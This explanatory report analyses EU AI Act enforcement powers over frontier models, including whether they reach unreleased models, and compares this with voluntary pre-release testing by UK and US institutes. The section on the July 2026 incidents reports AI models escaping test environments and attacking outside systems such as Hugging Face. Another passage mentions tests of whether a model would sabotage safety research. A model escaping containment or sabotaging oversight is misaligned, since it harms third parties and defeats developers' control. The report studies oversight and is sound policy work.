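Under Article 93, the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn without evaluating it first, as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate. But the Commission would find it hard to defend withdrawing a model it had never tested, unless an incident had already shown the danger or the company had refused access without a good reason.

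The provider can try to settle the matter in a structured dialogue. If it offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law. A settlement can bring improvements sooner than a court case, although negotiating one also takes time. If the company breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

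The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the facts at first sight show an infringement. It can even prevent a model from being made available on the market. This is the fastest way to stop a launch, but it doesn't give officials access to the model.

A provider might also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. Article 93 lets the Commission request measures, but the power to order interim ones appears only in the implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted to set detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. The Act also does not expressly list disobeying an interim order as conduct that can lead to a fine.

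### Fines and the right to reply

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

A company with a turnover of €200 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €15 million, since 3% would be only €6 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, the maximum is a smaller share of current turnover when a company is growing fast. If turnover doubles within a year, the 3% maximum equals 1.5% of current turnover.

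The same maximum fine applies to a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models, fails to answer an information request, gives misleading answers, ignores a measure under Article 93 or withholds access to its model.

Some sources give other figures for the fines. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) gave a range of up to 7% of turnover, but that ceiling applies to practices the Act bans outright, not to breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. Christoph understates the maximum for refusing information or access, putting it at 1% or €7.5 million. Those amounts apply when companies give false information about AI systems to national authorities or to the bodies that certify such systems.

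Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file if they agree not to share it with their client. The Commission must also consider commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

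These rights apply to fines, but the implementing regulation does not give the provider a hearing before the Commission decides to demand access. The Commission can also demand access without opening formal proceedings. It has five years to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

A fine imposed years later does not help officials who need to test a model this month. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments, which in other areas of EU law build up for each day a company refuses to comply, but it only clearly authorises ordinary fines. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, suggests that fines may come slowly. According to Christoph, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms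 in August 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### How the Commission has used its powers so far

The Commission began by asking questions, although before August it had suggested that it might move quickly to seek access to models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quoted a spokesman who promised that the Commission would obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Virkkunen said providers would have to answer information requests and, where necessary, give access to their models.

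Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models against theft, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send these questions to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the copyright rules.

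The article on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but the first ones must have been sent earlier, because Borak (2026) also reported them on the 26th for the news service MLex. She counted more than 30 recipients across the US, Europe and Asia but treated the questions on safety and on training data as one group. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) similarly reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. Euractiv and Mondaq separate the two sets. On their account, more than 30 companies received copyright questions, while an unknown, probably much smaller number received safety questions.

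The names of the recipients are also uncertain. *More than 30 AI companies were covered* reports that the Commission confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not disclose whether they were among the recipients. Virkkunen later told ECO that the requests had gone to "the largest companies" and that these had replied.

She also told ECO that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts for testing. This overstates the Act, because the firm commitment to use outside evaluators is in the Code of Practice. According to Arab 48, Virkkunen said in October that the Commission was guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes. Nothing in that report indicates that the guidance went out with the August requests.

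On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, asking how many incidents their models had caused, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. In mid-October, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had reported a request about incidents, but described it as covering security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Those topics closely match the August questions, so the article was probably referring to the August request rather than a separate one in October.

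None of these accounts reports a demand for access under Article 92. The Commission could have made one privately, since it does not have to announce such demands, but Virkkunen's comments in November make this unlikely. She said the AI Office was still analysing the August replies and spoke of investigations only as a possibility. The EU's testing of Mythos 5 was voluntary.

### Models from before August 2025

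A provider may also respond to a request by invoking the transition period, which gives it until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office can therefore already pursue a breach involving a model that entered the EU market in September 2025, but it must wait until the transition period ends if the model entered in June 2025.

This mainly affects compliance checks. When the Commission investigates a systemic risk, it does not have to suspect a breach, so it can probably demand access to an older model before August 2027.

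A company can also invoke the transition period for a new product by claiming that it comes from an older training run. The AI Office would then have to request and examine the training records before it could tell whether the company already had to comply.

### Whether the procedure can finish before a launch

The law does not fix how long the whole procedure takes, but the example from the previous section gives a rough idea. Pre-training ended on 29 June and the launch was planned for 1 October. Suppose the AI Office sends an information request that day, on 29 June, the company takes three weeks to reply, and officials take another three to analyse the reply. They then need two weeks to consult the Board and adopt a decision, and the company has one week to provide access. The tests last 20 business days, as the Code of Practice suggests.

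The August requests suggest a slower pace. On 9 November, 75 days after the first reports of those requests, ECO reported that the analysis was still under way. The right-hand column assumes that the reply and the analysis together take 75 days.

| Step | With a quick analysis | At the pace of the August requests |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | 29 June | 29 June |
| End of analysis | 10 August | 12 September |
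| Decision demanding access | 24 August | 26 September |
| Start of tests | 31 August | 5 October |
| End of tests | 25 September | 30 October |

With a quick analysis, the tests end six days before the launch, leaving almost no time to fix any problems. At the slower pace, the tests begin after the launch. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, because it had to read replies from many companies at once and could prioritize a single urgent case. On the other hand, the example allows three months between the end of pre-training and the launch, and a company may move faster.

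The AI Office can save about six weeks by investigating a systemic risk, because it does not need to send an information request first. On the same assumptions, it could start as late as 13 August and finish 20 business days of testing on 30 September. But it would need a reason to suspect a risk by mid-August, when it has the compute estimate and the company's Framework but not yet the Model Report. An incident during internal testing or a whistleblower could provide that reason.

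Even then, the company would not have to postpone its launch while the tests were running. The Commission would need a separate measure to stop the launch. The calculation also depends on the Commission having the power to demand access to a model that is not yet on the EU market, and that power is disputed.

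## Whether the Commission's power reaches a model that is not yet on the EU market

Article 92 lets the AI Office demand access to general-purpose AI models from their providers, and it does not mention release. The Office's power therefore depends on whether an unreleased model and its developer fit those terms. On a narrow reading of the Act, they do so only once the model is on the EU market, while on a broad reading the Act applies from the start of training. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

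The narrow reading fits the wording better. But even on that reading, the Commission could see some models before their general release.

### The text against early access

Article 2(1), which sets out who falls under the Act, covers companies that place an AI system on the market or put one into service, including for their own use. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing them on the market in the Union. This difference could mean that legislators deliberately left out models that a company keeps for itself. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out this argument in detail but does not find it persuasive.

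Article 2(8) more directly excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model reaches the market or goes into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

The definitions in Article 3 also suggest that the Commission's power does not reach a model that is not yet on the EU market. Anthropic and OpenAI already sell models in the EU, but Article 3 defines a provider in relation to a particular model, so selling one model probably does not make a company the provider of its next one. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes research and prototype models. Read literally, that exclusion leaves the AI Office nothing to evaluate before launch.

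Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Four members of the European Parliament read the Act the same way but consider this a gap that legislators should close, according to an AFP report carried in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*.

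One of the four is Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the Act. He also told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models and run independent evaluations. The two statements are compatible if he thinks these powers begin at release. When he spoke of restricting or recalling dangerous models, he meant models already on the EU market.

### The text in favour of early access

Article 52 is the hardest provision to reconcile with the narrow reading, because it may require a company to notify the Commission before training starts. If an unfinished model could never be a general-purpose AI model, no company would owe this notice until launch, when it would be nearly useless. At least one duty must therefore begin before launch. Defenders of the narrow reading can reply that Article 52 is an express exception, and that legislators would have provided for early access expressly too if they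 had wanted it.

The risks that providers must reduce under Article 55 include those that come from a model's development. This shows that legislators cared about what happens before release, but the duty may still begin only at release, when a company would have to account for its earlier development work.

Supporters of the broad reading can also cite recital 97 in the Act's preamble, under which models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. However, the same recital says that the obligations for models apply once a model is on the market, and it repeats the exclusion for models used only in research and development before then. The word "relevant" also leaves open which obligations apply at which stage.

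In any case, a recital cannot override an article, as the EU's Court of Justice has held in rulings that Pistillo cites. He uses them against a recital that seems to widen the research exemption, but they weaken the argument from "always" just as much.

The most direct support comes from the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. As Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) summarises them, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and continues through all later development and use, and the obligations apply throughout. The Commission likewise told Soares in September 2026 that the duties on systemic risk last from the start of that run until the model is retired. The guidelines show how the Commission will apply the Act, but they do not bind the Court.

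These provisions make more sense together if the duties cover the whole lifecycle but become enforceable only when the model reaches the EU market. If a company launched a model in the EU on 1 October after careless tests in August, the AI Office could then investigate the tests and fine the company, but it could not have demanded access to the model in August. This interpretation gives effect to both Article 55 and Article 2(8), with Article 52 as the only exception. It would give companies a reason to test carefully without giving officials access before the EU launch.

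### Five cases

The table shows when the AI Office could demand access on each reading.

| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Purely internal use | Only if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights | Probably, especially if staff in the EU use the model |
| Limited release with no EU partner | No | Doubtful, unless the company plans an EU release |
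| Limited release with an EU partner | Yes, once the partner gets the model for commercial use | Yes, possibly earlier |
| Release abroad with the EU blocked | No | Doubtful |
| New version of a model already sold in the EU | Yes, if both versions count as one model | Yes |

Even on the narrow reading, a model that a company uses only internally may fall under the Act. The guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market, listed in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, include using it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that screens customers' prompts for abuse may be essential to the service, and one that ranks job applicants in Dublin affects their rights. A model that only helps researchers plan experiments is much easier to keep outside the Act.

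Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, goes further. He points out that staff usually use a model inside an AI system, such as a coding agent with access to files and tools. Supplying a system for one's own use in the Union can count as putting it into service. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On this argument, the Act would apply once the company made the agent available to employees in an EU office.

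An exemption in Recital 97, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote, weakens the argument. It covers purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption would cover little if every internal coding agent put its model on the market. A company could also restrict the agent to staff outside the EU, although Pistillo thinks the Act might still apply if those staff shared its output with colleagues in Europe.

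A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models that a company specifically develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research. To find the limits of this exemption, Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law, which separates product development from scientific research and defines the latter as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train in order to study deception would be exempt, but a model that improves the company's next product would not. Pistillo accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because scientific research can be very large, as it is at the Large Hadron Collider. Still, a company that plans to sell a model would struggle to show that it developed the model solely for scientific research.

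Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are outside the Act. The period before release can be long. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it publicly. But he thinks Article 2(8) still excludes research and testing before internal deployment, so even his argument does not give the AI Office access to a model that staff are only testing.

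If a company supplies a preview of a model to ten American firms for use in the United States, it has not made the model available on the Union market. The broad reading doesn't help the Commission much here, because Article 2(1) still requires a link to the Union. A plan to sell the model in Europe later might provide that link, but the company can postpone or drop it.

The partners are often multinationals. If an American partner lets its engineers in Ireland use the preview, the developer may have supplied the model for use in the EU, depending on the contract. Mythos Preview raised this problem because its launch partners included companies with large European operations. CMS suggested in April that Anthropic could rely on the exclusion for research and testing, but the exclusion applies only if supplying the partners did not already place the model on the EU market. The price list makes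 it harder to describe the whole programme as research.

**Limited release with an EU partner.** Supplying a model to a single EU company can be enough to place it on the EU market, because the Act sets no minimum number of customers. The supply must, however, be part of a commercial activity. A bank that uses a preview to find flaws in its own software is using the model in its business. The developer can argue more strongly that the supply is not commercial if the bank only tests the model, sends feedback and may not use the results. Once the supply counts as commercial, the AI Office can demand access before general release even on the narrow reading.

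A company can therefore postpone EU supervision by leaving European partners out of its preview, but this also deprives those partners of time to repair their software. A commentary published on Mondaq describes the restricted supply of Mythos as the kind of precaution that EU guidance on systemic risk recommends. But the same precaution may keep a model outside the Act if all the partners are outside the EU.

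A company might sell a model to the public in the United States but block access from the EU. CMS considers it unclear whether the Act would apply if someone then used the model to hack systems in the EU. It might apply under Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers and users outside the EU when their AI system's output "is used in the Union".

This basis looks weak. The provision concerns AI systems, while the Article 92 power concerns models. It is also hard to argue that the victim of an attack "uses" the output. Recital 22 refers to output that is intended for use in the Union, and a company that blocks European customers can argue that it intended no such use. The Commission would have a better case if the block were mostly for show, for instance if the company knowingly served European customers through a foreign reseller.

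The Commission's best chance of seeing a model before any customer does is when the model is a new version of one already sold in the EU. The guidelines treat versions from the same large pre-training run as one model. If one version is already on the EU market, Article 2(8) does not exclude work on the next, because it only excludes work done before a model is placed on the market. The AI Office could then demand the new version while the company is still testing it.

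A company could reply that customers have never had the new version, and that its additional training has made it a different model. But companies benefit from the rule on versions when they claim the transition period for older models. A company that has relied on being treated as offering the same model to get more time to comply would find it awkward to argue otherwise when the AI Office asks for access.

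The rule covers training done after the pre-training run on tasks such as coding and hacking, and this training can change a model's abilities a great deal. It would cover Mythos 5.1, for example, if Anthropic built it from the same pre-training run as Mythos 5 and had already supplied Mythos 5 in the EU. It does not cover the first model from a new pre-training run, which may be the one officials most want to see.

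### Press claims about evaluation "before release"

Article 92 does not provide for a review before each launch. The Commission can evaluate some new versions, and models in limited release to EU customers, before regional release. It can evaluate the first model from a new run that early only on the broad reading. *The EU can now inspect AI models*, which The Next Web published when the Commission's powers took effect, is therefore wrong as a general account of the Act. It reported that the Commission could evaluate models "before regional release" and described the EU as one of two governments demanding pre-release review.

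The same article mentions a fine for blocking an evaluation, but this likewise applies only where the Commission is entitled to the evaluation. Virkkunen was more careful in June, when she said that access would become mandatory "where necessary" (quoted by Pisonero Hernández), but her statement left open whether this included unreleased models.

### The July 2026 incidents

The attacks that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 tested the limits of Article 2(8), because they had real victims even though the models were being tested. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

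OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, a research model that the company used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. If OpenAI never meant to sell that model, the Commission cannot wait for its launch and then examine how the company tested it. The Commission would have to show that either internal use or the attack had already brought the model under the Act.

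Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 tests and found that three versions of Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice* reports that the company blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, which had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic said that Claude had neither escaped nor deliberately tried to. One of the three models was Mythos 5, which a limited number of partners could use. If Anthropic ran the test after supplying Mythos 5 to its first EU customer, Article 2(8) would probably not exempt the test from the Act.

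Both companies briefed the Commission before going public. Financial Express describes the briefings as voluntary, so giving them did not amount to accepting that the Act applied to the tests. Euronews' report on the dispute included no response from either company, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI's Tom Gordon told The Next Web that the company had worked closely with the Commission on implementing the Act, but that does not show whether OpenAI thinks the Act covers its testing.

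In October, a Commission official told Euronews on condition of anonymity, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier similarly told AFP that the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for instance through a cyberattack.

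The Commission's statements are not entirely consistent. In September it told Soares that the duties apply from the start of pre-training, without mentioning an escape. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report, which Soares says the Act required, on an incident in May when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, adds that the first information requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission seems willing to ask about testing and to expect reports when it goes wrong, while leaving ordinary tests alone.

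No article of the Act provides that a model's escape ends the exclusion for testing. The Commission can argue that Article 2(8) covers only research, testing and development "activity", and that an attack on an outside company is none of these. This argument is plausible for the attack, but less so for the decisions that led to it, such as how the developer isolated the model, because those decisions are part of testing in the ordinary sense.

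The exception for real-world testing probably does not help the Commission either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. This describes a planned trial rather than an accident. Scannell also thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. A company has to supply a model to place it on the market or put it into service, and losing control of a model would not normally count as supplying it.

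Gori sees a comparable problem in EU product liability law, where a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether it is enough for an AI company to say it did not want the incident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. Article 55 supports the second approach because it requires providers to reduce the risks of development, which takes more than good intentions. But that duty applies only if the company is already a provider of the model, so the dispute still depends on the definitions.

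The official's formula also requires an escape, and Anthropic says there was none. Regnier's broader phrase, "loss of control", might cover a model that used a connection its developer had left open by mistake. The difference hardly matters to the victims, and it would be odd if the Act covered a developer whose barrier failed but not one that forgot to close a connection.

The Commission may soon have to choose its legal theory. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. People familiar with the plans said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that it received them on 24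 November. Punto Informatico expects the Commission's broad interpretation to lead to legal clashes.

Even if the Commission wins, it will not gain routine early access, because its argument requires an incident with effects in the EU. Officials could not use that argument to examine a model that stays inside its test environment but would be dangerous if released to customers.

### What a court would have to decide

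A company that receives a decision demanding access could ask the EU courts to annul it, or refuse access and contest the fine. Either case would probably still be undecided at launch, so a judgment would matter mainly for later models.

The court would have to decide whether a model in development can be a general-purpose AI model, and whether its developer is already the provider. Article 3 suggests that the answer to both questions is no, but Article 52 makes sense only if the answer is sometimes yes. The court could resolve the conflict by treating early notification as an exception. It could also hold that a model falls under the Act once its developer has made it ready for commercial use and intends to sell it in the EU. That would give the Commission much more power, but it would be difficult to reconcile with Article 2(8).

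A court would also have to decide whether Article 2(8) excludes the model itself from the Act or only the company's work on it. If it excludes only the work, the AI Office could argue that it can evaluate the model's risks without regulating the company's tests. But the company would still have to hand over the model during the period that the exclusion is meant to protect, so a court would probably reject this argument for a model that has never been used outside its developer's tests.

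In a case about internal use, the court would need to interpret two sentences of recital 97 that favor different outcomes. One treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The other exempts internal processes that are not essential for providing a product. Most disputes about frontier developers could depend on whether using a model to build the next commercial model is "essential" in this sense. The more of that work the model does, the harder it is to call the use inessential.

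In a case about a new version, the court would have to decide whether two versions from the same pre-training run count as one model. The Commission has a good chance of winning on this point, because it applies the rule consistently in its guidelines and companies also rely on it. In a case like Hugging Face, the court would have to decide whether harm in the EU can bring a model under the Act when nobody supplied it there. That case would be harder for the Commission because of the wording of Article 2(1), despite the obvious public interest in investigating the attack.

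## How voluntary testing agreements work in the UK and the US

UK AISI and CAISI test only models that developers agree to share, so the EU's legal dispute over unreleased models does not arise in the UK or the US. Both have gained far more experience with unreleased models this way than the Commission has. But their access depends on more than developers' willingness. In September 2026, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI.

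### From Bletchley to the agreements of 2026

Governments won their first broad promises of early access in November 2023, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The plan was not binding and did not specify how early a company would supply a model, for how long, or with which safeguards. The UK set up its institute after the summit, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have since founded similar bodies.

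The US turned the promises into written agreements. According to a community wiki, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the UK in the two governments' first joint evaluation. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. It stayed within NIST, the federal standards agency, but NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that it would now serve as industry's main point of contact in the government.

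CAISI has the broadest known set of agreements, covering Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, all in place by May 2026. Its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name. It is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

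The UK's AI Security Institute has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and describes its work with Anthropic as an ongoing collaboration. It also tests OpenAI's models before release. Such a memorandum records what both sides intend to do, and normally neither side can enforce it in court.

### One test from start to finish

The British test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026 shows how such an agreement works in practice, although some steps remain private.

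UK AISI began preparing the test long before it received the model. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional research company, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. A company that supplies a model therefore benefits from a test that it would have needed months and outside specialists to build.

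OpenAI then supplied the model. The company later said that the institute had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. This does not establish when the testers ran each test, and some runs may have taken place after launch. The testers worked with the safeguards disabled.

For each run, testers gave the model a computer connected to the simulated network but no passwords, and told it to take control of the research department's Windows systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

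These times show why a few days of access are not enough. Ten runs of GPT-6.2 Astra in a row would take

10 × 15.4 hours = 154 hours,

or more than six days, and ten runs of GPT-6 Astra would take almost 18 days. Testers can save time by running several copies at once, but only if the company gives them the capacity.

After testing, an institute normally tells the company what it found. None of the accounts of this test describes that report or gives its date. Only the outline of OpenAI's response is public. The company released the model with stricter protections against risky cyber requests and required extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access. OpenAI may have planned these measures anyway, so outsiders cannot tell whether the British results changed the release.

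The institute gave its findings to the prime minister before a speech on Monday 30 November and published them the next day. By then the model had been on general sale for about two weeks. The NCSC published its first public advice to British organisations at the same time, although officials may have warned some privately. The published report disclosed the test's limits, including a misconfigured router that had given the models an easier start than the testers intended.

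The AI Security Institute also received pre-release snapshots (versions saved during development) of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. With these, it studied whether a model would sabotage safety research if its developer used it internally. Early access matters more for these tests than for most, because the risk begins when the developer's staff start using the model.

### What is known about recent tests

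The next table covers six recent cases.

| Model | Known government tester | Timing | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | UK AISI | Before limited release in April 2026, with a newer version tested by May | Yes, in April and May |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Not stated | Yes, by May |
| Mythos 5.1 | US bodies, according to the *Financial Times*, but not UK AISI | Before limited release on 1 September | None known |
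| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Before release in September, which began with selected customers | Yes, including in December |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | Pre-release version; general release followed in mid-November | Yes, on 1 December |
| Google's Gemini models | None confirmed | Unknown | None known |

Testing can continue after a limited release, as it did with Mythos Preview, and can catch improvements that a single test at launch would miss. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute had tested a newer version of the model, which outperformed both the earlier version and GPT-5.5.

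The entry for Gemini does not rule out that someone tested these models. Google has an agreement with CAISI, and Google DeepMind has one with UK AISI, but an agreement does not prove that either body tested a particular version.

CAISI may well have tested most of the models in the table, since it had agreements with all three developers. This is difficult to check because the centre stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking why in August, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). NIST's page features one exception, an assessment of GLM-5.2, but it has limited relevance here. The Chinese company Z.ai released that model with open weights in June, so CAISI could test it without an agreement.

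### Why companies take part

Government testers can draw on intelligence about what hostile states are attempting and on classified knowledge about weapons. Developers can hire good hackers and biologists, but they have little access to this information. CAISI coordinates its evaluations with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. UK AISI can call on the NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

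A company's reputation also improves when a government test confirms its claims, as the British results did for Mythos Preview. The testers' reputation matters too. In *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026), Cambridge researcher Harry Law said that Anthropic may have wanted to use only the best external testers and to limit leaks and bureaucracy. He called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said that the British institute had a proven record. If he is right, a new institute with no record will struggle to get the access it needs to build one.

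Companies may also hope that cooperation will keep binding rules away. In the US, CAISI's mandate gives them some reason to, because it includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort on standards. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A competent voluntary tester is useful to a company in its own right, so the request need not be cynical, but such a tester also makes the case for a compulsory one look weaker.

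Voluntary testing is a fairly modest burden for a company as long as the company can set the terms. It risks a leak, has to spare staff and computing power, and may receive unwelcome findings shortly before a launch. Fewer companies would probably volunteer if a government asked for much longer tests or for the right to publish whatever it found.

### The White House plan for vetting before release

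Schaefer reported on 12 May 2026 that the White House was weighing an executive order that would require the government to vet models before release. Trump planned to sign a broad order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

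Accounts differ on how strict the abandoned draft was. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes 90 days of mandatory testing. A legal analysis, Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, calls the cut from 90 days to 30 the most significant change in the final text. Making a compulsory test voluntary would presumably have been more significant, so the White House may have already dropped compulsion in an earlier draft.

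The order that Trump signed on 2 June is voluntary. It "expressly disclaims" any intention to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, puts it. It works in three steps:

1. A developer submits a model for evaluation.
2. Government agencies measure its hacking ability with a classified benchmark. If the model passes a threshold that they have set, they designate it a "covered frontier model".
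3. The developer gives the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The last step covers limited release, which many press reports missed. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), for instance, refers to vetting up to a month before public release. For a model like Mythos, which went to selected partners first, government access could begin months earlier than that. If a company planned to supply partners on 1 October and sell the model generally in December, the voluntary access period under the order would begin on 1 September.

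But 30 days is a maximum, and the government cannot extend it or block the launch if it dislikes the results. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) also notes the lack of a veto.

In return for taking part, companies can work with the government to choose which trusted partners get the model early. Mondaq observes that the order sets no criteria for this choice. The order therefore gives officials an informal say over who, including foreign governments, can use or test a new model, without requiring the officials to explain their decisions.

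The US government already had such influence before the order. Schaefer reported in May that it opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models* reports that when Anthropic widened access on 2 June, the company said it had first worked closely with the government for several weeks.

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the details. An official said in August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September the White House had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Classifying the benchmark is reasonable, but keeping the framework itself secret is harder to justify, because outsiders cannot tell what companies have agreed to or whether they are complying.

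The framework also left CAISI's role unclear. The order gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (under the Pentagon) and the cybersecurity agency CISA (under Homeland Security), and only required them to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. But Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes the centre as part of the framework. Citing The Information, it says that two White House officials had helped manage CAISI for about six months by October, and that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

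One of the two managers was National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. His office was also the source of the request about the British institute.

### Why UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had not given UK AISI access to the model, although it had given access to comparable American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

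The report is almost certainly correct. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

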